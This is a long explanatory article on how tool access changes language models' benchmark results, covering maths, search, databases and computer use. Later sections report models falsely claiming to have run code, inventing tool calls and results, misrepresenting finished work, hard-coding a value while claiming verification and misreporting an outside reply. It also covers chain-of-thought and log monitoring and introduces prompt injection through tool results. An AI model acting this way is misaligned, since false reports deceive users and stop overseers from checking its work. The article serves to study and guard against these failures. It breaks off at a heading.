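The model with the tool solved slightly more problems in 8 attempts than the text-only model in 256. Its lead on Omni-MATH shrank only from 15 points to 14 as the number of attempts rose, whereas models trained on text alone typically lose their lead altogether. With 256 attempts, 15.4% of the Omni-MATH problems (about 79) became solvable with the tool, while 1.8% (about 9) were no longer solvable.

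The tool seems to have helped even with problems that are not mostly calculation. Lin and Xu had Gemini 2.5 Pro read each problem and an outline of its solution, then rate from 1 to 5 how far a standard algorithm would solve it. The gain was largest on the problems rated most computational, but it was still about 9 points on those rated least computational. The ratings are one model's judgement, so some problems in the lowest group may suit a computer better than their scores suggest.

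A problem can also look abstract and become computational partway through. One asks for how many pairs of whole numbers m and n, each up to 100, a polygon with m sides of length a and n sides of length b can fit in a circle of radius a + b. The model worked out by hand that a solution must satisfy

m · arcsin(x/2) + n · arcsin((1 − x)/2) = π

for some x between 0 and 1 other than 0.5. It then wrote a program that tested all 10,000 pairs and counted 940. The reduction to an equation needed mathematical insight, but without Python the model would have had to find another way to count the pairs.

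In another problem, the model used Python to guide its search for a solution rather than to compute the answer. It suspected that the answer was √3, tried a few more cases in Python, and then turned to an algebraic proof.

The model with the tool had gone through reinforcement learning on mathematics problems, while the text-only results came from Qwen3-8B without that training. Part of the difference in results could therefore come from the training, especially with a single attempt, where reinforcement learning helps most. Lin and Xu also trained a text-only version, but they didn't use it in the comparison with many attempts. The cap of 16,384 tokens probably also hurt the text-only model more, since it had to write out every calculation.

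Training is a less likely explanation for the gap at 256 attempts, because text-only training usually adds little there and often lowers the score. But in one comparison by Wu and colleagues, text-only reinforcement learning raised another Qwen model's AIME 2025 score at 256 attempts from 50.0% to 56.7%, which is two more problems out of 30.

Two studies kept the training more equal. Feng and colleagues trained the same model with and without code, and Cheng and colleagues ran a single trained model with and without code. Python raised accuracy in both studies, so the tool itself helps. But average accuracy can't show whether the tool made new problems solvable.

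*Discovery and Reinforcement of Tool-Integrated Reasoning Chains via Rollout Trees* (2026) comes closer to answering that question because it includes a measurement from before tool training. Qwen3-4B-Thinking received hints to use code, and on 36% of the training samples, at least one attempt with Python was correct while all the text attempts failed. More text attempts would have lowered that share, but the result suggests that a model can benefit from a tool before it has practised with it. No one seems to have directly replicated or refuted the Omni-MATH experiment.

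### Databases, search engines and test suites

For a mathematics problem, a model without tools lacks only the means to do the work. For the Lyon question, it also lacks the purchase records. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* describes text-only reasoning as a sequence of states,

s_{t+1} = (x, [y_{<t}, a_t]),

where x is the prompt, y_{<t} is the text so far and a_t is the next token. Everything in the new state comes from the prompt or from the model itself, whereas a tool result adds something from outside.

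Lin and Xu informally extend their argument to search engines and databases. The less predictable a result is, the less likely a model is to write it by chance, just as when the random function has more bits. A list of the 487 customers' names would be practically impossible to guess, but the number 487 is much easier. A model that guessed evenly among 1,000 numbers would have a 23% chance of guessing it at least once in 256 attempts. The question would then count as solved under pass@k, even though the sales manager couldn't tell which guess was right.

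Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, tried to separate the effect of having a search tool from the effect of training with it. They tested versions of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on HotpotQA questions, with 64 attempts per question and up to five rounds of search. On questions that compare two things, every version went from almost no correct answers without search to more than 80% with it. The figure without search seems too low, because many such questions have only two possible answers and 64 guesses should often include the right one. That setup may have kept the model from answering at all.

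Training had a much smaller effect. Some questions require two successive searches, such as finding a film's director and then the director's nationality. The untrained model solved 77 of 100 such questions with search. After reinforcement learning, the model solved five more but failed one that it had solved before. Zhai and colleagues conclude that training expanded what the model could do, but a difference of five to one could easily be chance. In the same experiment, when the models worked on mathematics problems without any tool, the trained and untrained models each solved three that the other didn't. A question that the untrained model gets right once in a hundred attempts would also look unsolvable in about half of all sets of 64 attempts.

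Zhai and colleagues attribute the improvement to reweighting, in which training makes the model use the better of its existing strategies more often. On this evidence, the search tool supplied most of what the model had lacked, and training mainly helped it reason about the search results.

A test suite gives the model feedback on its own attempts. If a model writes a correct program 20% of the time, ten independent attempts will include at least one correct program 89% of the time, but without tests neither the model nor the user knows which one it is. If the model can run a reliable test suite, it can discard the failures and return a program that passes. Lin and Xu make a similar point about checkers in general, which let a model drop a wrong line of work and lose only a few tokens.

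Feedback also lets the model correct the faulty line instead of starting over. How much this helps depends on the tests. A suite that checks only the total number of customers would pass a program that counts customers in the wrong city, and tests written by the model may contain the same misunderstanding as its program.

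## What reasoning models gained from tools in practice

Separating the effect of reasoning from the effect of tools requires four results on the same questions: with neither, with tools only, with reasoning only, and with both. Most published tests report only two of these. OpenAI's BrowseComp paper (2025) comes closest to reporting all four.

### BrowseComp under four conditions

BrowseComp has 1,266 questions on subjects such as history, science, politics and entertainment. *Improving and Evaluating Open Deep Research Agents* (2025) explains that people wrote them to be hard to solve, with short answers that are easy to verify. A question might ask for the title of a research paper and give only a range of years and the colleges that two of its authors attended. Finding the title could take hours, but checking a proposed one takes minutes.

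OpenAI tested GPT-4o with and without a browser, o1 without a browser, and Deep Research. Deep Research is a product from February 2025 in which a reasoning model searches the web at length and writes a report.

| Model | Without browsing | With browsing |
|---|---|---|
| Chat model | 0.6% (GPT-4o) | 1.9% (GPT-4o) |
| Reasoning model | 9.9% (o1) | 51.5% (Deep Research) |

Browsing added 1.3 points to GPT-4o's score. Without browsing, o1 scored 9.3 points more than GPT-4o. Combining the two would give a score of about 11% if the gains added and about 31% if they multiplied. Deep Research scored higher than both estimates, probably because these questions take many searches, and a browser helps little unless the model abandons failing searches and tries other approaches.

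This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of browsing, though, because OpenAI built Deep Research on an early version of o3, a stronger model than o1, and trained it specifically for browsing. Giving o1 a browser would probably have helped less. The special training may not have mattered much, since o3, a general model, scored 49.7% with a browser, according to Wizwand's *Web Browsing and Navigation on BrowseComp*, a page that collects published scores. But o3 had also learned to use tools during its training.

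The choice of questions also lowered some of the scores. The question writers checked that ChatGPT couldn't answer them, with or without browsing, so GPT-4o was almost certain to do badly. They also checked that an early version of Deep Research couldn't answer them, which makes Deep Research's score of 51.5% more impressive.

Scores have since risen above 90%. OpenAI's September 2026 launch post, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports a score of 91.5% for the model. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 had already reached 93.3% in June with several agents working together, and 88.0% with one, according to figures collected by R&D World (2026).

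Models can now answer many BrowseComp questions without searching. The Decoder's *AI search agents often confirm what they already know* describes a study in which Fan and colleagues took the search tools away from eleven models. MiniMax M2.5 still answered 44.5% of the questions correctly, more than four times o1's score. M2.5's training text may have contained the relevant facts, or even the questions, which had been public for some time.

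Fan and colleagues then gave the models a search tool but removed every document that supported the right answers. MiniMax M2.5 fell to 8.0%, and Kimi K2.6 fell from 25.5% to 2.3%. The Decoder concludes that fruitless searches lead models to abandon correct guesses. This may also have been reasonable caution, since finding no support for a guess is a reason to doubt it. To reduce the role of memory, the team wrote LiveBrowseComp, a set of 335 questions that each depend on a fact from the 90 days before its creation.

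The four-way comparison is also getting harder to repeat. According to TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026), developers can't turn off reasoning in Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released on 9 November 2026. Testers can therefore only compare how such a model performs with and without tools.

### Mathematics with Python

On the 2025 AIME, o4-mini solved 92.7% of problems without tools and 99.5% with a Python interpreter. Its failure rate fell from about 1 in 14 to 1 in 200. The larger o3 reached 98.4% with Python.

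OpenAI warned against comparing these results with those of models without tools, because a computer makes the AIME much easier. Human contestants can't use calculators, and every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, which a short program can often find by trying all the possibilities.

These results are now mainly of historical interest, because the larger open model that Cheng and colleagues trained also scored 99.2% with Python.

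### Search and Humanity's Last Exam

Humanity's Last Exam is a set of 2,500 very hard questions from many academic fields, some with images. Several companies have tested models on it both with and without tools, usually a search engine and a code interpreter. The figures for o4-mini are from OpenAI and date from April 2025, and the others are from R&D World.

| Model | Without tools | With tools | Gain in points |
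|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 14.3% | 17.7% | 3.4 |
| GPT-5.5 | 41.4% | 52.2% | 10.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 49.8% | 57.9% | 8.1 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 56.8% | 64.7% | 7.9 |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 59.0% | 64.5% | 5.5 |

Tools helped every model, but much less than on BrowseComp. Many of the exam's questions test expert reasoning, so finding a relevant page isn't enough to answer them. The weakest model, o4-mini, gained the least. Tools removed about 4% of its failures, compared with 13% to 18% for the four newer models. This fits the BrowseComp result, where the stronger reasoner gained more from web access.

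Mythos 5 scored 2.2 points higher than Mythos Preview without tools but 0.2 points lower with them. Better reasoning or more knowledge can therefore raise a model's score without tools but not its score with them, perhaps because the newer model can recall some facts that the older one had to look up.

OpenAI's September table gives only scores with tools, 57.2% for GPT-6 Astra and 65.0% for Claude Fable 5.1. In November, Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* listed 74.2% for its newest model. Measuring how much of Anthropic's lead comes from better searching would require matching scores without tools. Astra scored slightly higher than Claude Opus 5 on BrowseComp, 91.5% to 90.8%, but trailed it by more than 6 points on Humanity's Last Exam, so a model that is good at finding obscure facts won't necessarily lead on expert questions.

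The tools can also differ. *Humanity's Last Exam*, a web page that summarises Anthropic's tests of Mythos Preview, lists web search, page retrieval, code execution and tool calls made from within programs. The harness also condensed the conversation every 50,000 tokens, which let the model process up to 3 million tokens on a question, more than a simpler harness would have allowed.

A model with a search engine may also find the answer to a test question online. When OpenAI tested o3 and o4-mini, it blocked sites where it had caught models cheating, and it used another reasoning model to read every attempt. If that monitor found that a page existed mainly to give the answer to the question, OpenAI marked the attempt wrong. OpenAI allowed ordinary reference works, even if they contained the answer. Anthropic similarly blocked sites and used a model to review the transcripts.

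These checks can make a score too high by missing a leaked answer, or too low because a model that comes across a solution might have solved the problem anyway. OpenAI found that most of the attempts it marked wrong involved problems whose exact solutions were on several sites unrelated to the exam.

### Customer records and business software

τ-bench tests whether an agent can use a company's database to serve a customer. Another language model plays the customer, who might want to exchange a pair of shoes or change a flight. The agent has to find out what the customer wants, follow the company's written policy and make the right changes with its tools. A program then compares the database with the expected result. A model without tools would fail almost every task, so the useful comparison is between chat models and reasoning models that have the same tools.

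In the 2024 paper that introduced τ-bench, GPT-4o completed fewer than half of the tasks overall. It was also inconsistent, succeeding in all eight attempts on fewer than a quarter of the retail tasks. That December, OpenAI reported that o1 scored 73.5% on the retail tasks and 54.2% on the airline tasks. These scores suggest a gain from reasoning, but OpenAI may have used different simulated customers from those in the original test.

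The simulated customer can cause a task to fail, for example by giving the wrong order number. OpenAI noticed that such errors were more common in the retail tasks when it tested o3 and o4-mini. It averaged five runs and also reported results with GPT-4.1 as the customer, because GPT-4.1 followed instructions much better than GPT-4o. The simulated customer's errors may therefore have caused some of o1's failures.

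τ²-bench, a 2025 successor to τ-bench, gives tools to the customer as well as the agent. In its telephone-support tasks, the agent has to talk the customer through changing settings on a phone that the agent can't control directly.

By late 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic had replaced τ-bench in their launch tables with harder tests. One is AutomationBench, from the software company Zapier. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5*, it measures whether a model can complete business tasks from start to finish. GPT-5.6 Sol completed 18.1% of the tasks, and its successor, GPT-6 Astra, completed 41.4%. In Anthropic's November table, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon leads with 53.9%, ahead of Fable 5.2 with 51.4%. All of these models reason and use tools, so the rise shows how far the combination has improved since o1, but not whether reasoning or tool use improved more.

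### Whole computers

An agent can also operate a computer as a person does, by looking at the screen, clicking and typing. The original OSWorld benchmark tested this with tasks that take a person about two minutes, and the best models now complete around 80% of them. XLANG Lab and its collaborators built a harder version, described in *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), with 108 tasks that take a person a median of 1.6 hours.

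In one task, the agent has to file an expense claim. It reads the company's instructions, finds receipts in an email account, matches them with bank charges and looks up the employee's details in an earlier report. While it works, a new email arrives that changes what the claim should contain. The documents also contradict each other on one point, which the agent should ask the user about before submitting.

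A program checks the final result against an average of about 27 checkpoints per task. Testers then report two different scores. *RSIAgent* (2026) defines them for N tasks as

Partial = 100 · Σ sᵢ / N and Binary = 100 · Σ 1{sᵢ = 1} / N,

where sᵢ is the share of the available credit that the agent earned on task i, and 1{sᵢ = 1} is 1 if it earned all of it and 0 otherwise. If an agent completes one task and gets 90% of the credit on another, its partial score is 95% and its binary score is 50%.

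The difference matters a great deal in practice. An expense claim with the wrong account code could pass most of its checkpoints and still come back from the accounts department. These are the June 2026 results with several tool calls allowed per step:

| Model | Full completion | Partial credit | Tool calls per task | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 20.6% | 54.8% | 482 | $72.40 |
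| Claude Opus 4.7 | 18.2% | 48.9% | 597 | $33.60 |
| GPT-5.5 | 13.0% | 49.5% | 150 | $25.50 |

GPT-5.5 earned slightly more partial credit than Opus 4.7 but finished fewer tasks. Raising its step limit from 150 to 500 made almost no difference. Opus 4.7 improved from 13.9% to 18.2% when the harness let it send several actions at once, so tool design mattered as well as the model.

The agents were mostly good at clicking, typing and writing code. They failed because they forgot a condition, missed a message, guessed when they should have asked the user, or didn't check their work. The hardest tasks depended on information that wasn't in the instructions, which the agent had to find and keep up to date.

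Later results are much higher, but the companies report only partial-credit scores. OpenAI reports 72.6% for GPT-6 Astra on a revised version with 82 tasks that don't need internet access. Anthropic reports 89.3% for Fable 5.2 on the offline tasks of OSWorld 2.1, a newer version. Astra scored 79.5% on that version, about 7 points more than in OpenAI's table, so some of the apparent progress since June comes from changes to the test or the way it was run.

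These partial-credit scores don't show how many tasks an agent fully completed. An agent with 89.3% partial credit might complete most tasks, or it might make one small mistake in nearly all of them. Opus 4.8 completed a fifth of the tasks. If it had passed each of 27 checkpoints independently with a probability of 54.8%, it would have completed almost none, so it must have done some tasks perfectly and others badly.

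### Small errors over many steps

Part of the difficulty of long tasks is arithmetic. If an agent gets each step right with probability p, and any error ruins the task, it completes n steps with probability

P = pⁿ.

An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time completes a 20-step task in 82% of attempts. Opus 4.7 needed an average of 318 tool calls per OSWorld 2.0 task when it made one call at a time. At 99% reliability per step, an agent would complete a 318-step task 4% of the time. To succeed 90% of the time, it could make no more than about one error per 3,000 steps.

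Completion rates fell as tasks got longer. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 completed between 20% and 24% of the tasks that take a person less than 45 minutes. No model in that comparison completed more than 10% of the tasks that take between 137 and 163 minutes, and none completed any that take longer. Longer tasks may also contain harder steps, so compounding may not be the only cause.

The formula underestimates the success rate of an agent that can correct itself. If the agent with 99% reliability at each step notices and fixes half of its errors, its effective reliability is 99.5%, and its chance of completing 318 steps rises from 4% to 20%. Reasoning between calls should help the model catch errors, because it can compare a result with what it expected. But the models that XLANG Lab examined devoted less than 7% of their activity to recovering from errors and repairing them.

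### The price of a finished task

Failed attempts also cost money, so the cost per attempt understates the cost of a completed task. Dividing the cost per attempt by the completion rate gives about $351 for each OSWorld 2.0 task that Opus 4.8 completed, $196 for GPT-5.5 and $185 for Opus 4.7. Switching from Opus 4.7 to Opus 4.8 would complete 2.4 more tasks per hundred for an extra $3,880, or about $1,600 for each additional completed task. These figures exclude the work of checking which attempts succeeded.

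Using tools also takes time. In OpenAI's simulations of OSWorld 2.0, GPT-5.6 Sol needed roughly 75 minutes per task and GPT-6 Astra about 40. That is acceptable for work that can wait, such as an expense claim, but not for a customer on the phone.

Prices are falling quickly. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Sol, an OpenAI model from November, matches GPT-6 Astra on the firm's overall index at about 15% of the cost per task.

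Comparisons between companies need more care. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* reports OpenAI's claim that GPT-6.2 Astra beat Fable 5.2 by 5.5 points on Agents' Last Exam, a test of professional work, at about 5% of the cost. Astra was scored on 122 tasks but Fable on only 113, because the leaderboard left out nine in which another model had stepped in. OpenAI also ran Fable at its maximum reasoning setting and Astra at "xhigh". The nine missing tasks could have affected the 5.5-point lead, but they can't explain a twentyfold difference in cost. A change of harness can matter even more, as it did for GPT-5.6 Sol on ARC-AGI-3.

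### Expectations and long tasks

OpenAI released o1-preview in September 2024 without browsing or function calling, which it planned to add later. By April 2025, it expected o3 and o4-mini to chain several tools, typically in less than a minute. In OpenAI's example, the model would answer a question about California's energy use in the coming summer by searching for public data, writing a forecast in Python and drawing a graph. OpenAI called this a step towards a ChatGPT that could carry out tasks independently.

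Models now work on single tasks for hours. Tom's Hardware's *Claude Fable 5 brings Mythos to the masses* describes how Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton School, gave Claude Fable 5 a 19-page specification for software that sorts and analyses free-text survey answers. The model worked for nine and a half hours and produced what he called an "extremely sophisticated" tool, one that researchers had needed for years but nobody could profitably build. This is one user's opinion of one project, and he may have chosen to write about it because it went well.

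Anthropic says that in its own testing, Fable 5.2 worked on loosely defined engineering problems for days and coordinated hundreds of other agents, sometimes more than a thousand. The company's product page doesn't include a completion rate for such projects, but it lists a score of 41.3% on the Remote Labor Index, a test built from freelance projects, compared with 17.9% for Fable 5.1.

Results were weaker on GDPx, a test that the research firm SemiAnalysis announced on 2 November 2026, a week before Fable 5.2 came out. According to Tamindir's Turkish news report *En İyi Yapay Zeka Ajanı Yeni Testte Yüzde 12'yi Geçemedi*, the test covers eleven professional fields, gives agents up to eight hours per task, and runs each model in its own company's harness where possible. Claude Opus 5.5 came first, completing 12% of tasks at $51.41 per task. Gemini 4 Carbon completed 10.9% at $16.29 per task.

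Safety filters account for some of the failures, because they stopped Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra from doing certain work in fields such as biology and cybersecurity. They are less likely to explain the failures in finance, where an agent had to find what it needed among thousands of files and only Gemini 4 Carbon scored above zero. In law, every model scored zero.

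## Invented tool calls and misplaced trust in results

A model that fails a task may still report success. Models also call tools that don't exist, ignore correct results and make calls they don't need. Training that scores only the final answer, and not the steps that led to it, probably encourages all of this.

### Claims about calls that never ran

In *Investigating truthfulness in a prerelease o3 model* (April 2025), Chowdhury, Johnson and colleagues at Transluce, a non-profit research lab, tested an early version of o3 without giving it any tools. It often claimed to have run code anyway. In one conversation, a tester asked for a large random prime number, and o3 said it had checked its answer with a program. When the tester pointed out that the number wasn't prime, o3 attributed the error to a copying mistake. It then said it couldn't recover the real prime because it had closed the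 Python session. In another conversation, it claimed to have run code on its own MacBook Pro.

The team found the first cases by chatting with the model. It then used an automated language-model investigator to draw out similar claims in many more conversations, and a model-based search tool to find the false ones. OpenAI's reasoning models claimed to have run code more often than its GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 chat models did. Since the conversations were meant to provoke such claims, the counts are better for comparing models than for estimating how often ordinary users would encounter them.

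Transluce suggested several causes but couldn't test them without access to o3's training. One is that training rewards correct answers but not admissions of failure. Suppose a correct answer scores 1 and anything else scores −1. A guess that is right with probability g scores 2g − 1 on average, and an honest "I can't compute this" scores −1, so guessing does better on average whenever g is above 0. If the honest reply scored 0, guessing would do better only when g was above one half. When a person or another model scores the answer, claiming to have checked it in Python may also raise the score, because the scorer may not see whether any code ran.

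Another possible cause is the loss of a tool that was available during training. A model that always had Python in training may act as if it still does, as the small model trained by Cheng and colleagues did when it invented the output of its own programs.

The third cause is that OpenAI's models lost their earlier chain of thought when the user sent a new message. If the user then asked "How did you get that number?", the model had its answer in context but not the reasoning that produced it. It could report that the reasoning was missing or write a plausible account, such as "I ran a short script."

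A model with working tools can also invent a result when the harness returns nothing. yurukusa (2026) collects user reports about Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, running Claude Opus 4.8. In these reports, when one of several parallel calls failed and the harness cancelled the others, the model sometimes reported output for calls that had produced none. The evidence is anecdotal, but one easy precaution is to have the harness return an explicit "cancelled, no result" for every call it drops, so that the model doesn't have to interpret missing output.

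### Calls to missing or irrelevant tools

OpenAI's tests of o3 had already suggested that more reasoning could lead models to make up more information. On questions about people, o3 made more correct claims than o1 but also more false ones. In *The Reasoning Trap*, Yin, Sha and colleagues (2025) asked whether training a model to reason also makes it more likely to invent or misuse tools.

The benchmark covers 296 tools, with two requests for each that a model can't fulfil without that tool. In one condition the model has no tools, and in the other it has only an irrelevant one, such as a calculator for a question about the weather. The model should always say that the necessary tool is missing, and another language model judges whether it does.

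The main experiment used reinforcement learning to train Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on tool-use tasks. One version had to write out its reasoning before each call, and another called tools directly. The last two rows of the table show attempts to repair the version that reasons. The reward column measures how well each version does when the right tools are available.

| Version | Invents or misuses a tool, none available | Invents or misuses a tool, irrelevant one available | Reward on tool tasks |
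|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 34.8% | 54.7% | 0.22 |
| Trained without written reasoning | 41.4% | 63.6% | 0.28 |
| Trained with written reasoning | 90.2% | 100.0% | 0.45 |
| Same, told not to use unlisted tools | 87.5% | 98.9% | 0.44 |
| Same, trained to prefer honest replies | 55.8% | 71.4% | 0.34 |

The version that reasons also learned far more from its training, so written reasoning isn't the only difference between the two trained versions. But its error rate without tools also rose about twice as fast relative to reward, by about 55 points for a gain of 0.23, compared with 7 points for a gain of 0.06 in the other version. General instruction-following barely changed, and the score on the Berkeley multi-turn test rose from 13.6% to 23.5%, so a developer who watched only those scores would have seen an improvement.

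Training on the GSM8K word problems, which involve no tools, also raised the error rates. Yin and colleagues think that reinforcing confident chains of reasoning teaches a general habit of filling gaps. The fact that every GSM8K problem has an answer may matter just as much, because a model trained on them never practises saying that it can't help.

The evidence from other models is weaker. Versions of Qwen and Llama trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs did much worse than the ordinary chat versions. But DeepSeek built them from models that lacked the usual chat training, and that training might have taught them to decline. Qwen3 allows a cleaner test because a developer can switch its reasoning on and off.

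| Model | No tool, reasoning off | No tool, reasoning on | Irrelevant tool, reasoning off | Irrelevant tool, reasoning on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 4.1% | 5.4% | 36.2% | 56.8% |
| Qwen3-32B | 5.1% | 8.8% | 46.6% | 50.7% |

All four rates rise, but with 296 requests per condition, only the smaller model's 20-point increase is clearly more than chance. The increase from 4.1% to 5.4%, for example, is a difference of four requests. Even with reasoning on, both Qwen3 models almost always responded that they had no tools, so a reasoning model doesn't necessarily behave like the one in the main experiment.

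The wording of the tests may also have raised the rates. Requests in the no-tool condition named the missing tool, as in "Please use the get_restaurant_address tool", which implies that it exists. In the condition with an irrelevant tool, the instructions told reasoning models to think and then make a function call, although the right response was to make none.

The best repair was direct preference optimization, which trains a model on pairs of responses, one marked as better. When the tool was missing, the better response said so. When the tool was available, the better response used it, so that the model wouldn't learn to always refuse. Invented tool calls fell sharply, but so did the reward, from 0.45 to 0.34. The repaired model was still more useful than the original, but it also still invented more calls. Yin and colleagues conclude that reducing invention "unavoidably degrades utility",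 which is too strong a claim to base on two repairs to one small model.

### Ignoring a right answer and accepting a wrong one

A correct result from a real tool call doesn't help if the model ignores it. Xu, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *When to Trust Tools?*, used a language model to audit more than 32,000 attempts at mathematics problems by models trained to use Python. In 40% to 60% of the wrong attempts, the model's reasoning contradicted the tool's output, and the model followed its own reasoning in more than half of those conflicts. For every model and test set they examined, the model rejected a correct tool result in at least 15% of the wrong attempts.

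One problem asks for the square of the shortest distance from the origin to the curve y = x²/2 − 9. With u = x², the squared distance is

u + (u/2 − 9)² = u²/4 − 8u + 81,

which is smallest at u = 16, where it equals 17. The model's program returned 17, but the model had reached 18 by reasoning and gave that as its answer.

Training may encourage models to ignore a tool's result in favor of their own working. A reward for the final answer is the same whether the answer came from the tool or from the model's own working, so a model that is usually right on its own is rewarded for many attempts in which it ignored the tool.

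Always believing the tool would be a mistake too, because a program can compute the wrong thing, as Qwen3-30B-Thinking's faulty counting program did. (A result can also be wrong because somebody has tampered with it, which calls for other defences.)

Xu and colleagues try to separate these cases by how confidently the model wrote its code. They take the highest probability the model gave to any token at each of the n positions in the program and compute the geometric mean,

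C = (p₁ · p₂ · … · pₙ)^(1/n).

If C reaches a threshold, the harness inserts a sentence telling the model to accept the result and answer. Otherwise, it inserts one telling the model to use the result to rethink its reasoning. The method needs no further training and raised average accuracy on five sets of problems by 4.1 to 7.5 points, depending on the model.

ReTool's 32-billion-parameter model gained the most, rising from 53.3% to 66.7% on AIME 2024. But Feng and colleagues had reported 67.0% for ReTool without this help, so part of the gain may only make up for a weaker test setup.

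The score can also be high when the program solves the wrong problem, because it measures the model's certainty about what to write next. A single doubtful choice barely lowers the score of a long program. If 200 tokens have a probability of 0.99 and one has 0.4, C is still about 0.985.

### Calls that the model didn't need

Models trained to use Python also call it for sums they could do themselves. If a correct answer earns the same reward after four calls as after none, training does not discourage the unnecessary ones. Imitation training can make the problem worse, as in ReTool, whose examples replace manual calculations with code.

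An unnecessary tool call takes time and can fail. In *AdaTIR*, Fang and Sun (2026) show a model that sent some algebra to a Python solver, got an error, tried an irrelevant search and ended with a wrong answer. A model trained with their method solved the same problem without calling a tool.

The method penalises calls only on easier problems, which it identifies as those where fewer than 80% of a group of attempts fail. It penalises only correct attempts, and the penalty grows with the number of calls N as sin(π/2 · N/4), up to the limit of four calls. One call therefore incurs 38% of the maximum penalty and two incur 71%.

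Subtracting a penalty for tool calls directly from the reward could destabilise training, as Lin and Xu's bonus for early calls did. Fang and Sun instead compute the advantage for correctness separately and cap the adjustment for calls, much as ASPO does. They still allow a small adjustment in groups where every attempt is correct, so the model learns to prefer fewer calls on the easiest problems.

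The table compares two versions of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, one trained with ordinary GRPO and one with the penalty.

| Test | Calls per problem, GRPO | Calls per problem, AdaTIR | Accuracy, GRPO | Accuracy, AdaTIR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 0.83 | 0.02 | 91.0% | 92.8% |
| AMC 2023 | 1.44 | 1.02 | 74.7% | 72.3% |
| AIME 2024 | 2.02 | 1.45 | 33.8% | 37.1% |
| AIME 2025 | 2.01 | 1.57 | 27.1% | 27.3% |

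Tool calls almost disappeared on school-level problems and fell by 28% on AIME 2024, while overall accuracy changed little. With tools switched off, the AdaTIR model beat the other model by 4.8 points on AIME 2024, so it had also become less dependent on Python.

Company data may be a harder case for this kind of penalty. The query that lists the spellings of "Lyon" is unnecessary when the database spells the city only one way. If most training databases had consistent spellings, a penalty on extra calls could teach the model to skip this query, and it would then undercount in databases where spellings vary.

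### What the 2026 system cards measure

System cards, the safety reports that companies publish with new models, now include tests for false claims about tools and finished work. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes a simulation in which GPT-5.6 Sol rewrote the last reply in past ChatGPT conversations. GPT-5.6 Sol was about 30% less likely than GPT-5.5 to misrepresent what work it had completed.

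In OpenAI's own coding work, GPT-5.6 Sol took seriously unwanted actions more often than GPT-5.5, and staff sometimes saw it fabricate research results, though OpenAI describes the rates of such misbehaviour as low.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes two tests relevant to invented tool use. One uses coding tasks chosen to elicit false reports, including claims of actions or checks the model never performed and tool access it never had. At maximum reasoning effort, GPT-5.6 Sol made false reports at four times Astra's rate. The other test gives the model a question that would normally need a search while the search tool is broken. Sol failed to mention the broken tool in its final message ten times as often as Astra.

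According to hugobowne's *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of Anthropic's results for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic tests for related failures, including claims to have tools that nobody provided. Anthropic also reports that Claude Sonnet 5 hallucinates markedly less than Sonnet 4.6, although that result covers invented content in general.

The rates seem to have fallen, at least between OpenAI's last two flagship models on OpenAI's own tests. Astra is the more capable of the two, which suggests that a model can be honest about tools without being less useful. None of these tests measures how often a model ignores correct results or makes unnecessary calls.

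### Checking the claim against the log

According to OpenAI, false reports are more serious than ordinary mistakes because they make it harder for people to supervise the model. The sales manager may see only the final message, and can't tell from "I queried the database and found 487" whether a query ran. Asking the model is a poor check, as the tester with the prime number found.

Reading the chain of thought helps, but it can miss false claims in the final message. In tests with broken tools, OpenAI found that GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning often mentioned the failure, treated it as temporary, or even included a plan to disclose it. The final message could still present unverified work as done, and a monitor that read only the reasoning had no access to that message.

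The harness provides better evidence because it runs the calls and can record each one with its arguments, result and time. A program can then check each action claimed in the final message against this log. If the message reports a database query and the log contains none, the claim is false. If the query returned an error, or if 487 appears in none of the results, the program can flag the answer for human review. Some flags will be false alarms, since a model may correctly calculate a number from several results. The harness has to write the log itself because a log written by the model could contain the same inventions as its answer.

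A complete log shows that a call ran and what it returned, but the model may still have misread the result. AI Digest's *What Do We Tell the Humans?* follows a group of AI agents that emailed charities about a tool they had built. One charity, Heifer, replied that it couldn't accept their request. Claude Sonnet 4.5 told the other agents that Heifer had "validated" the tool, and later told another charity that Heifer had tested its loading speed, a test o3 had run. A log would have confirmed that Heifer replied, but someone would have had to read the reply to catch the error.

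A tool call can also run without doing the work the model claims. In one case from OpenAI's internal use, GPT-5.6 Sol edited a research draft to say that it had computed and verified an equation, but the script assigned the expected value to the result instead of calculating it from the integral. This claim could have passed a check for a script and a matching number, so a reviewer has to read the code as well as the log entry. In the Lyon example, the manager would need someone to read the query and notice, say, that it used calendar quarters when the company's quarters start a month earlier.

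## Hostile instructions in what a tool returns

The text a tool returns may contain instructions written by an outsider, even when a log shows that the call ran and what it returned. Prompt injection means hiding such instructions in content that a model will read, so that the model acts against its user's wishes.

### One stream of text

The harness joins the developer's instructions, the manager's question, the model's earlier output and every tool result into one sequence of tokens. Markers show where each part begins, and training can teach a model to give the user's words more weight than tool results. But the model computes its next token from the whole sequence, so a sentence in a database field can still have the same effect as a sentence from the manager.

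Databases used to have a similar weakness. If a program pasted text a customer typed into a query, the database could run part of that text as a command. Developers fixed this by sending the query and the customer's text separately. But a language model has no separate input for text that it should treat only as data.

An injection is direct when the attacker types it into the conversation and indirect when it arrives through a tool. Indirect attacks scale easily because the attacker doesn't have to choose a target. Anthropic points out that one piece of text on a public web page can compromise any agent that reads it.

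### Three conditions for stealing data

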